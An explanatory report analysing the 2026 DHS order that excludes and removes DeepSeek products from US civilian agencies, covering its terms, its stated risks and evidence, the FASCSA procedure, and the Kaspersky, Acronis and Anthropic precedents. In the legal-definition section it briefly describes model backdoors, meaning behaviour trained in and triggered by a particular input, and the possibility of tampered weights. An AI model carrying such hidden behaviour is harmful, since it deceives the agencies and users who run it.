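# Why DHS banned DeepSeek from US civilian agencies: data transfer to China and supply-chain risk

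## What did DHS order, and what is DeepSeek?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It makes large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and offers them as an online service and as files anyone can download. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek products and requires them to remove any they have. These are the executive-branch agencies outside defence and the intelligence community. DHS was concerned that text officials type could reach the Chinese state and that the app and the models may themselves be unsafe. Some of these concerns apply only to the service DeepSeek runs in China, while others, if valid, would also apply to downloaded models running on an American server.

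### The company and its models

DeepSeek was founded in July 2023 and is owned by High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund, according to *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (February 2025), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. It became widely known outside China in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower cost.

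Restrictions followed within weeks. NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek, according to *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Members of Congress from both parties backed a bill to ban it from government devices. Inside Global Tech found the speed of the response more remarkable than the concern behind it, since similar concerns had already led to a procurement rule against telecommunications equipment from Huawei and other Chinese makers. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in the same month, The Korea Times reports in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). US civilian agencies had no single rule, so each decided for itself whether to block DeepSeek. The Department of Commerce confirmed that it had done so, according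 to Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

DeepSeek released a model on April 24, 2026, promising sharply lower costs, and another, V4.1-Flash-1017, on October 17, 2026. The October model was its latest when the ban became public two days later. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, remarked on how close together the two events were. But the order dates from the summer, so the October model cannot have prompted it.

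### Three ways to run a DeepSeek model

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer gives it enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until it predicts that text well. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each.

A user gives the finished model a prompt, which is the text they type plus any accompanying documents. A computer then runs the weights on that prompt to produce an answer. Engineers call this step inference. Software splits the prompt into short pieces called tokens, turns each one into numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. This produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

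The computer running the model usually needs the prompt in readable form. Encryption can protect the text in transit, but whoever controls that computer can read and keep it. The weights do not change during inference, so they hold no record of the conversation. If a prompt is logged or sent overseas, the software around the weights does it.

Much depends on whose computer runs the model. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's app or website, or whose program calls its programming interface, is using the hosted service. Their text goes to servers that DeepSeek controls, which send back the answer.

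DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models. CSIS notes that anyone can download and modify such open-weight models. Another company, known as a third-party host, can therefore run them on its own servers and sell access. A customer's prompt then goes to the host, under the host's terms and the law of the host's country, and DeepSeek need not learn of it. The customer may not know that DeepSeek is involved either. For example, a firm can build a document-summarising tool on an open-weight model, give it a new name, and mention the model only in the small print or not at all.

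An organisation can also run a copy of the model on its own machines. Inference works without a network connection, so prompts need not leave the building. A model of R1's size needs a server full of specialised chips, but DeepSeek has also released much smaller models that fit on a good laptop.

These arrangements are easy to confuse. Johnson, for instance, paraphrases DHS as saying that DeepSeek's models store data on servers in China, although services, not models, store user data. DHS's own wording was more careful. It placed DeepSeek's servers in China and tied its complaint about account data to "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models", as quoted in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026).

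### What agencies have to do

DHS published Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 in the Federal Register, the US government's official daily journal, as an appendix to *Notice of Order Regarding Exclusion and Removal of DeepSeek Products* (document 2026-21447, docket DHS-2026-0628). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and copied it to Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget. Mullin acted on a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), an interagency body that the act created for this purpose. The fullest press account of the terms is Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the notice at length.

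Under the act, exclusion means a ban on purchases. Agencies may not buy from DeepSeek or its affiliates, effective "immediately after issuance of this Order". The ban covers new contracts, lists of products that an agency has already approved, service providers' equipment lists, and e-commerce markets. A ban on new contracts alone would have left a sizeable gap, because employees can get tools through the other channels without a new round of competitive bidding.

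Agencies must immediately remove any products they already have from DeepSeek and its affiliates, or ask for an exception. The same applies to third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase that the notice reportedly leaves undefined.

For open-weight models, removal probably matters more than exclusion. The weights are free to download, so an official can put a copy on an agency machine without buying anything, and a ban on purchases would hardly affect that copy. The duty to remove covers it, assuming DHS counts a downloaded model as a DeepSeek product, which the broad wording suggests.

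Reporters describe the third-party clause differently. Woollacott takes it to cover any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models, whereas EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) refers to "some third-party services". In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) expects such products to be hard to track. That seems right, since a product's name may reveal little about the model inside it.

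DHS also "encouraged" agencies, until removal is complete, to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep fuller logs, tighten controls on data exfiltration (the unauthorised copying of data out of a system), and flag unusual activity. These measures are voluntary. Johnson interprets them as a precaution in case someone has already compromised a network through DeepSeek.

The precautions work best for the hosted service. When a computer contacts DeepSeek's servers, the connection appears in the traffic records, and an administrator who knows the servers' addresses can search for it. A tool from a third-party host also appears in the records, but under the host's address. A copy of the weights on an agency's own machine may generate no outside traffic, so administrators would have to search the machines to find it.

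### Who has to comply

The order binds the civilian agencies of the executive branch, including the Departments of the Treasury, State and Justice. It does not cover their national security systems, which US law defines, roughly, as systems that are used for intelligence work, military command or weapons, or that hold classified information. It also does not cover systems for compartmented information, which is intelligence material with extra access rules beyond ordinary classification. DHS left these systems out because the act assigns them to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

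The DHS order does not cover the intelligence community's national security systems. A separate law prohibits the DeepSeek application, and any successor application or service, on those systems, according to the summary in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing the software, including from systems that contractors operate, and allows exceptions for national security and research. It appears to be the December 2025 law that Bot Mutiny, citing a TechCrunch report, describes as the forerunner of the DHS order.

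The intelligence law applies only to the intelligence community, and the DHS order does not cover national security systems. On these descriptions, a national security system at a civilian agency with no intelligence role would fall under neither. The intelligence law also targets an application or service, and its summary does not mention products that other companies build on DeepSeek's models, whereas DHS explicitly named those products.

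The Korea Times and Udinmwen both stress that private companies and members of the public remain free to use DeepSeek. Woollacott reports that the ban does apply to prime contractors and subcontractors serving federal agencies. These statements are compatible under the federal rules for such orders. eCFR's *General Regulations* (2021) places no general duty on bodies outside the federal government to remove or exclude a product, but it makes an exception, which presumably covers contractors. A bank that uses DeepSeek to draft its marketing therefore doesn't need to act, but a firm that processes an agency's records with a tool built on DeepSeek has good reason to check its contract.

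### When the order took effect

The press has given two dates for the order, and July 24, 2026 has better support. Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) both report that this is the original release date printed on the order. Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also dates the order to July. Johnson, who wrote the day before the notice appeared in the Federal Register, dates Mullin's letter June 26.

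Both dates could be correct if Mullin signed the letter in June and DHS released the order in July. The June date could also be a mistake. No other account mentions it, so July 24 is the safer date to use.

The public found out on October 19, when the notice went on public inspection, the Federal Register's preview of forthcoming documents. The Register published it on October 20. EconoTimes counts 87 days between the listed release date and the filing. During that time, a vendor that watched only the Federal Register could not have known about the ban, but DHS could have told agencies directly. Johnson takes the date on the letter as a sign that the ban had been in place for months.

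After the news came out, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. Early reports included no response from DeepSeek.

### Exceptions

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect civilian government networks. The application must give a "compelling justification", such as national interest or the effect of removal on a mission-critical function. It must also describe any other measures that would reduce the risk. CISA answers in writing whether it approves or rejects the request.

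Unlike the intelligence law, the reported terms contain no standing exception for research. A civilian agency that keeps DeepSeek's models to test them would apparently have to apply for an exception like any other agency. It is also unclear whether an agency may keep running a product while CISA considers its request. Agencies must remove products immediately "or seek an Exception", which could be read as letting them wait for the answer, though DHS may not have intended that.

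Press reports also disagree about the deadline for requests. Johnson says agencies must submit them 60 days in advance, but Bot Mutiny quotes the order as allowing requests "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". The direct quotation should outweigh Johnson's paraphrase. It also makes more sense, because agencies had to remove the products at once, leaving no later date from which to count back 60 days.

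It is unclear when the 60 days began because, as Bot Mutiny observes, the notice does not explain how the window relates to the July release date. If the window opened on July 24, it closed on September 22, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. If it opened on publication on October 20, it runs until December 19. The word "issuance" favours the earlier date. On that reading, an agency that discovered in November that a supplier had built a product on DeepSeek's models could get an exception only if CISA chose to accept a late request.

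## What reasons does the order give, and on what evidence?

Mullin gave his reasons in a part of the order headed "Summary of Risks from Source". In federal supply-chain law, a "source" is a supplier, in this case DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny quotes this part at greatest length, and Johnson quotes most of one more sentence. Their quotations contain seven claims, some of which Mullin presented as facts and others only as possibilities. Most of the seven concern only the hosted service.

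| No. | Claim | Worded as | Applies to | Likely cited source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek is a private company in China, and its servers are there | Fact | Company: everything it makes. Servers: hosted service | Privacy policy |
| 2 | Chinese law gives state cyber and intelligence bodies wide access to private companies' infrastructure | Fact | Hosted service | House committee report |
| 3 | DeepSeek collects personal data at sign-up and may track and fingerprint users | Fact (collection), possibility (tracking) | Hosted service | Privacy policy |
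| 4 | Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Possibility | Hosted service | Privacy policy |
| 5 | Such data, alone or combined with public information, could yield useful intelligence | Possibility | Hosted service | None apparent |
| 6 | The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Possibility | Model files, on anyone's servers | NowSecure study of the iOS app |
| 7 | The iOS app has several critical vulnerabilities | Fact, on researchers' authority | The app only | NowSecure study of the iOS app |

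Bot Mutiny names three of the sources in the order's footnotes but does not match most of them to particular claims. The matches for the first four claims are guesses based on each source's subject.

### From a prompt to Chinese intelligence

Mullin called DeepSeek a "privately-owned" foreign company based in China, and did not allege that the Chinese state owns or runs it. He connected the company to the state through Chinese law, writing that the legal system "permits extensive authority" for government cyber and intelligence bodies to access private companies' infrastructure. In the passages that reporters quote, he did not accuse the state of having taken any user's data from DeepSeek.

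The claim about Chinese law matters for the hosted service because a company's infrastructure includes the servers that hold its users' data. It could also matter for the downloadable models, since a government with access to DeepSeek's machines could in principle tamper with a model before the company released it. Mullin did not make that connection in the quoted passages.

He states as fact that creating an account on a DeepSeek-hosted instance "collects" personally identifiable information, meaning details such as an email address that point to a particular person. He says only that DeepSeek "may also track and digitally fingerprint users". Device fingerprinting means recognising a user by the combined technical traits of their device, such as its model, screen size and language setting. Johnson's paraphrase drops the "may" and presents the fingerprinting as fact.

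Mullin was more cautious than necessary when he wrote that prompts "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" to China if government employees or vendors use them. If DeepSeek's servers are in China, every prompt to its hosted service goes there, and the only uncertainty is whether the prompt contains sensitive data. With an American host, the transfer itself would be uncertain. Bot Mutiny describes the claim as being about prompts entered into DeepSeek's own applications, which suggests that Mullin meant the hosted service.

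Mullin then argued that this information, alone or combined with what is already public, could give China "actionable intelligence" (information specific enough to act on) about Americans and government programmes. He is right to consider combined data, because a prompt can look harmless by itself. Suppose an official asks the chatbot to tidy up an email about a late contract. The email doesn't name the programme, but the account contains the official's address and a public staff directory lists the office. An analyst with all three could work out which programme is in trouble and whom to approach about it. Telling staff not to type secrets would therefore reduce the risk but not remove it. However, the risk depends on prompts or account details reaching China.

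Johnson observes that some of DHS's concerns could also apply to American AI models. The concerns about account data and prompts do, since any online chatbot receives both. DeepSeek differs in where its servers are and which government has power over them. For the user's data, both differences disappear when an American company runs the same model on American servers.

### The models and the app

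Only one of the seven claims is directly about the models: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." If this is correct, it could apply to an American host or an agency's own laptop as much as to DeepSeek's servers, because they can all run the same weights. That makes it the most important claim for anyone who uses DeepSeek's models without its service.

It is also the vaguest. In the quoted passages, Mullin did not name an infected model, a piece of malware or a damaged system. Almost any complicated software "may contain" vulnerabilities, and no test could fully rule them out.

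Mullin also cited security research by NowSecure, a company that tests mobile apps. He wrote that it had found that DeepSeek's iPhone app "contains multiple critical vulnerabilities". Bot Mutiny calls the research "open-source", which in government usage normally means publicly available. The term does not refer to open-weight models here.

According to *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an analysis by the AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, the app study is the only research that DHS cited for its sentence about malware. If so, the citation does not support the sentence. The app only relays text to and from DeepSeek's servers, where the model runs, so researchers could study all of the app without examining the model's weights. A flaw in the app, such as a badly protected connection, would not show whether the model was safe. An agency that ran the weights on its own machines would not need the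 app.

The Stochastic Parrot also searched all six pages of the published document and did not find the word "weights". The site is automated, so its claims call for some caution, but this one is easy to check. DHS's drafters wrote about "DeepSeek-hosted" instances, so they knew that a model can run in more than one place, but they didn't apply this distinction in the rest of the argument.

The order's best-known phrase blurs the same distinction. Johnson, the Associated Press and Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, all quote Mullin as writing that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors". Another version has "numerous", but "multiple" is better supported. A threat vector is a route by which harm could reach a system or its data. Mullin's seven claims describe about three: data going to China, a flawed app, and harmful model files. Only harmful model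 files would be a danger from the models themselves, and DHS offered the least evidence for that.

### What DHS cited and what it left out

DeepSeek's privacy policy is good evidence of what the company collects, since a company has little reason to exaggerate that, but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese state obtains. A company might acknowledge in its privacy policy that it complies with official requests, but it would not normally disclose there how many it received or what officials did with the data.

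The House report in the footnotes is almost certainly *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House select committee on China in 2025. In its subtitle, quoted in PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*, the committee accuses the Chinese Communist Party of using DeepSeek for "Spying, Stealing and Subverting U.S. Export Control Restrictions". The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called DeepSeek a weapon "designed to spy on Americans". In the quoted passages, Mullin wrote about what the Chinese authorities could obtain, but did not call DeepSeek a tool built for spying. The report is also a secondary source, and the committee was using it to recommend tighter export controls. How much it adds to the case depends on its evidence, some of which may be the same privacy policy and security research.

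Parts of the government had a broader case against DeepSeek than the one Mullin published, including several public allegations that do not appear among the reported reasons. A senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations. If DHS could show this, its argument about data would be considerably stronger, because a company that helps willingly doesn't need a law to compel it. Reuters also reports that an interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist, but the administration held off adding it to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

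Mullin's reasons also do not include distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In an advisory on September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of doing this to American models on a huge scale. Bot Mutiny notes that the DHS order does not cite the advisory, but the order is dated more than six weeks earlier. The accusation itself was older, so DHS could have included it, but it was probably right not to. Copying an American company's model may harm that company, but it doesn't give anyone access to an agency's systems.

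It is harder to explain why DHS would leave out the government's own tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has evaluated DeepSeek's models twice, and The Stochastic Parrot found neither evaluation in the footnotes. MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025) summarises one of them, in which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the models lagged behind American ones in security, performance and cost. NIST tested the models rather than a phone app, so its results bear directly on the "other security vulnerabilities" in Mullin's sentence. However, MLex's summary does not mention malware, and a model can be less secure than its competitors without containing any.

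The reported reasons do not include censorship, though an agency might reasonably worry about it in a tool that summarises news or drafts briefings. A model trained to give censored answers can give them on an American server too, so this concern, unlike the one about Chinese servers, would also apply to third-party hosts.

### Why some outlets found no reasons

The BBC and The Hacker News reported that DHS had given no specific reasons for the ban, although other outlets quoted several. This is probably because the Federal Register document has two parts. The first is a notice signed by DHS's general counsel, James H. Percival II, which announces the order and says that DHS issued it after reviewing the FASC's recommendation "and affiliated evidence". The second is an appendix containing Mullin's signed order, with the summary of risks. A reporter who read only the notice could easily have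 concluded that DHS had given no specific reasons.

The two outlets may also have meant only that DHS described no actual incident. That would be correct, at least for the quoted passages. Mullin's reasons were about what could happen, and he did not identify an official whose data had reached the Chinese state or an agency that DeepSeek's software had damaged.

### The evidence DHS has not published

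DHS published neither the FASC's recommendation nor the evidence that went with it. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council can take referrals from inside or outside the government and reviews both public and non-public information before making a recommendation. The "affiliated evidence" on DeepSeek could therefore include intelligence reports or confidential material from a company, or it could be little more than the sources in the footnotes.

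DHS was fairly open by the standard of the first order under the act. In 2025 the Director of National Intelligence barred intelligence agencies from buying the products of Acronis, a Swiss software company. The public entry for that order, which Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces, describes the basis only as information relayed to Acronis in a notice. The public learned almost nothing from this, though Acronis presumably learned more. DeepSeek may likewise have received a fuller explanation than Mullin's summary, but no report describes one. (DHS's drafters may even have worked from the Acronis order. The Stochastic Parrot found the name "DeepSeek AG" in the document, alongside the names of two Hangzhou companies. AG is a German and Swiss company form, which suits Acronis AG but is an odd one for a firm in Hangzhou.)

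The missing file doesn't show whether DHS has classified evidence of malware in DeepSeek's models. If DHS had such evidence, it would probably keep it secret to protect its sources, and if it had none, it would have nothing to publish, so the public could see the same six pages either way.

The order gives no example of malware in DeepSeek's model files, which makes it somewhat less likely that DHS had an unclassified discovery to report. Companies and other governments run the same files, so an agency that found malware in them would have a strong reason to warn everyone, and a concrete example would also have made the order much more persuasive. The lack of an example is little evidence either way about a classified discovery.

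Other classified material on Chinese models exists. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on them with a classified annex. One of the report's findings is that such models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". But the report appeared about four months after the order and covers Chinese models in general. Its public annex on military ties is about Zhipu, a different developer. The report therefore doesn't show what the FASC knew about DeepSeek when it made its recommendation.

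### The argument as premises and a conclusion

DHS's published claims amount to two separate arguments. One is about data:

1. The hosted service sends prompts and account details to servers in China that DeepSeek controls.
2. Chinese law allows the state to obtain what is on those servers.
3. Officials and vendors may enter sensitive information, and even harmless-looking text can become useful when someone combines it with public data.
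4. Therefore, using the hosted service could give the Chinese state intelligence on Americans and government programmes.

The other is about software:

5. DeepSeek's iOS app has critical vulnerabilities.
6. DeepSeek's models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities.
7. Therefore, DeepSeek's software could harm the systems that run it or expose their data, whoever owns those systems.

DHS concluded from these two arguments that civilian agencies should exclude and remove everything the order covers. The conclusion also depends on the risks being serious enough, and narrower measures weak enough, to justify such a broad ban. Mullin did not state that premise in the quoted passages. As a narrower measure, an agency could block DeepSeek's app and website but still run the weights on a machine with no internet connection.

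The argument about data cannot support the whole ban, because it concerns text sent to DeepSeek's servers, and a model on an American host's servers need not send any there. The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) similarly observes that the order's scope is broader than its discussion of hosted instances. To justify removing third-party products on security grounds, DHS would need to show that they also send data to China or that the models inside them are unsafe. The reported reasons do not include data transfer by third-party products, and they include unsafe models only as a possibility, apparently with no research behind it except a study of an iPhone app.

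## What does the law require before a supplier can be excluded?

Mullin described what DeepSeek's products could do but identified no harm they had done. FASCSA lets an official exclude a supplier because of a risk, without proof that anyone has exploited it. But the risk has to be of a certain kind, the government has to follow a set procedure, and the supplier can challenge the exclusion in only one court.

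### The definition of supply-chain risk

The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, usually called section 4713, defines supply chain risk in a single long sentence, and each part of it matters for DeepSeek.

The test covers "the risk that any person may" do certain things. "May" means the test is about future conduct, and "any person" means the wrongdoer need not be the supplier. A Chinese official who orders DeepSeek to hand over prompts would count, and so would a thief who breaks into its servers. DHS therefore did not need to show that DeepSeek itself wants to harm the United States.

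The law next lists the acts it covers, which are to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Taking prompts from DeepSeek's servers is extracting data. A backdoor, meaning behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular input is present, would be an unwanted function. An accidental flaw, like those NowSecure reported in the iPhone app, matters because somebody could use it to extract data, although the flaw itself is not an act.

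The acts can happen at any stage of a product's life, from design through distribution and operation to retirement. The law calls the products "covered articles", which include software and "cloud computing services of all types". The term therefore covers DeepSeek's own hosted service, the model hosted by an American company and, almost certainly, a downloaded copy of the weights.

The last part concerns the effect and requires that the person act "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation or the information on it. This rules out some complaints about DeepSeek, such as distillation, which harms competitors rather than agencies.

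Both of DHS's arguments fit this definition. The data argument concerns extraction, and the software argument mainly concerns sabotage and unwanted functions. The definition sets no minimum probability, so under its wording even a remote possibility of malware is a supply-chain risk. Only the procedure and the courts can therefore keep officials from excluding suppliers at will.

### Two routes to exclusion

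FASCSA created two ways to exclude a supplier, and lawyers and reporters often use the act's name for both. The same definition of risk applies to each.

| | Single-agency exclusion (section 4713) | FASC order (section 1323) |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends it | The agency's own chief acquisition officer and chief information officer | The FASC |
| Who decides | The head of the agency | The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence |
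| What it covers | That agency's purchases and subcontracts | Purchases and existing products across many agencies |
| Supplier's chance to reply | 30 days, or after the decision if the matter is urgent | 30 days, unless extended |
| Used against | Anthropic (2026) | Acronis (2025), DeepSeek (2026) |

A FASC order is the more drastic of the two because it overrides the judgement of individual agencies. Title 41 of the U.S. Code (Public Contracts) normally makes the head of each agency responsible for assessing supply-chain risks and then "avoiding, mitigating, accepting, or transferring" them. Before the order, a civilian agency could decide that a DeepSeek model on an isolated laptop was an acceptable risk, but now it needs CISA's permission.

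### From referral to order

A case can begin with a referral from inside or outside the government. Private companies may send the FASC information about a supplier, but the council's rules in the eCFR do not require them to.

The FASC then reviews the supplier. Its members come from several departments and include NIST, so the council could consult the government's own tests of DeepSeek's models even though the order does not cite them. Its published rules, in part 201-1 of Title 41 of the Code of Federal Regulations, list factors to consider. Among them are:

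- what the product does and what data it can access
- the setting in which agencies use it
- the security and integrity of the product and its supply chain
- a foreign government's ownership of the supplier or influence over it, including the laws of the country where it operates
- whether the product sends data outside the United States
- whether the supplier or the government could reduce the risk
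- how credible the available information is

The list is open-ended and has no scoring system, so the council can decide how much each factor matters. Nearly every factor counts against DeepSeek's hosted service. The result is more mixed for a copy of the model weights on an agency's own machine, because the data can stay there, but the developer is still in China and someone could still have tampered with the files.

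If the FASC recommends an order, it must summarise its reasons, discuss the less intrusive measures it considered, and explain why they were not reasonably available. For DeepSeek, an obvious less intrusive measure would have been to ban only the hosted service. If the council considered and rejected that option, its reasons should be in the recommendation, but Mondaq notes that FASC recommendations are not public.

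The council must then notify the supplier and explain the basis as fully as national security and law enforcement allow. The supplier has 30 days to object. According to Mondaq, the council and the deciding officials have discretion over how to treat the objections and can act at any time after the 30 days.

The recommendation goes to the three officials in the table, each of whom decides for a different part of the government. According to the regulation on FindLaw, they review the recommendation, the supporting material and any reply from the supplier, and then "determine whether to issue an order".

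### Did DeepSeek have a chance to reply?

No public record shows whether the FASC notified DeepSeek or whether the company replied. If the council followed the law and gave DeepSeek the full 30 days to reply, the notice must have arrived by about June 24, a month before the order. The public would not have heard of it then, because such notices stay confidential until the official issues the order.

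The Federal Register notice does little to show whether DeepSeek replied. Bot Mutiny quotes the phrase "affiliated evidence" from it, which could include a reply but need not.

No report mentions a lawsuit either, and the deadline for DeepSeek to bring one may have passed. The act gives a party 60 days from the day it "is notified" of an order. As with agencies' requests for exceptions, the deadline was September 22 if the 60 days began on July 24. If they began on publication, it is December 19, a Saturday, which in practice means the following Monday. The earlier deadline seems more likely because the act requires the official to notify the supplier on issuing an order.

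### How a court would review the order

A supplier can challenge a FASCSA order only in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). The law bars every other kind of review, including the bid protests that companies often use to challenge purchasing decisions. Only the Supreme Court can review the D.C. Circuit's decision.

The U.S. Code lists five grounds on which the judges can strike an order down:

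1. It was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.
2. It violated a constitutional right.
3. It went beyond the powers that the law gives the official.
4. It lacked "substantial support" in the evidence.
5. The government did not follow the required procedure.

None of these grounds allows judges to overturn an order just because they would have decided differently. To decide whether an order is arbitrary, a court checks whether the official considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasoned explanation. "Substantial support" means enough evidence for a reasonable official to reach the conclusion, which is much less than proof.

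The judges look at the material the official relied on when issuing the order. DHS could not support a weak order with evidence it found later, such as the House committee's report of November 2026. But the record would include the FASC's recommendation and could include much more than the six pages DHS published.

DeepSeek would receive the unclassified part of that record, except for privileged or otherwise protected material. The government would show classified information only to the judges, and that information could be enough to support the order, so DeepSeek's lawyers might have to argue against evidence they had never seen. Even so, a lawsuit is probably the most likely way for more of the government's unclassified case to become public.

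The law gives the right to sue to parties that the government has notified, which may exclude American companies that host DeepSeek's models. These companies have the best argument against the order, because their customers' prompts may never be sent to China, and they have federal business to lose. But the order names DeepSeek, and DHS had no duty to notify each host. A host could argue that publication in the Federal Register counted as notice. If the court disagreed, the ban on other lawsuits could leave the host with no way to challenge the order.

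### Kaspersky and Acronis

Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) in December 2018, after a dispute over the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab. In September 2017, DHS had used an older cybersecurity law to direct civilian agencies to find Kaspersky's products within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 and begin removing them after 90. DHS cited the company's ties to Russian intelligence, Russian laws that could compel the company to help, and the deep access that antivirus software has to a computer. It later gave similar reasons for banning DeepSeek.

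Congress soon put a ban on Kaspersky products into law, including those the company had developed only in part. Kaspersky sued, but in 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban as a reasonable precaution, even though the government had not shown that Kaspersky had helped Russia attack a federal system. FASCSA then gave officials a standing procedure for excluding suppliers, so Congress did not have to legislate against them one at a time.

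The comparison with Kaspersky supports DHS's case against the hosted service more than its case against the open-weight models. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and regularly contacts its maker for updates, so installing it on an American machine did not remove the risk. DeepSeek's weights need no connection to the company and can only process what other software gives them. The weights could still have hidden behaviour, but Kaspersky's products posed a more direct danger.

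Nearly seven years passed before anyone used the new procedure. The first order, against the backup and security software maker Acronis, took effect on July 11, 2025. The law firm Morgan Lewis says it is indefinite and covers all products and services from Acronis, its parent and its affiliates. The order also binds contractors that support the intelligence agencies. The public entry, which the law firm Crowell & Moring reproduces, also bears the date September 15, probably the day it was posted. If so, the order became public after about two months, compared with almost three for the DeepSeek order.

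The entry directs readers to a noticeboard on JWICS, the government's top-secret network, for more information. Contractors with access to that network may have learned there why Acronis was a risk. No court ruling on the order is known, so it shows how officials use FASCSA but not whether judges will accept that use.

### The Anthropic ruling

The leading decision on FASCSA concerns Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic prohibited the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on February 26, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk on March 3, and his department told Anthropic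 the next day. On March 6, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth used the single-agency route, so the FASC had no part in the decision. But the same definition of risk and the same five grounds for review apply to DeepSeek.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the act covers. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The department therefore could not be sure that Claude would work when needed.

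The majority rejected Anthropic's argument that Congress had written the law to deal with hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, neither of which requires a bad motive. The majority's concern was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, considers this a troubling precedent because a supplier that openly enforces its contract could now count as a supply-chain risk.

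Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point, reading the act as a response to "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a product. Her reading fits the other verbs in the list better, since sabotage and malicious tampering both involve ill intent.

The majority also gave the department "more deference" on questions involving "assessments of national security". The court had shown similar caution in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was under way. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that in that decision the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

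The judges also rejected Anthropic's complaint about unfair procedure. The department had notified the company only after making the decision, which the act allows in urgent cases, and had then given it a fair chance to object.

A federal court in California had reached a very different result a month earlier, in a separate case Anthropic brought over Hegseth's use of another procurement law. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". CCIA reports that she found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic. Her ruling shows that a judge can scrutinize a claim of national security, but she was not applying FASCSA, and her court cannot hear challenges to FASCSA orders.

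The D.C. Circuit's decision may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

### What the ruling means for DeepSeek

If DeepSeek sued in time, it would probably lose on the hosted service. The ruling prevents it from arguing that it means no harm. Even a victory for Anthropic on rehearing would not help DeepSeek much. DHS doesn't need the majority's broad reading, because a foreign intelligence service secretly collecting officials' data is the kind of threat Henderson thought Congress had in mind.

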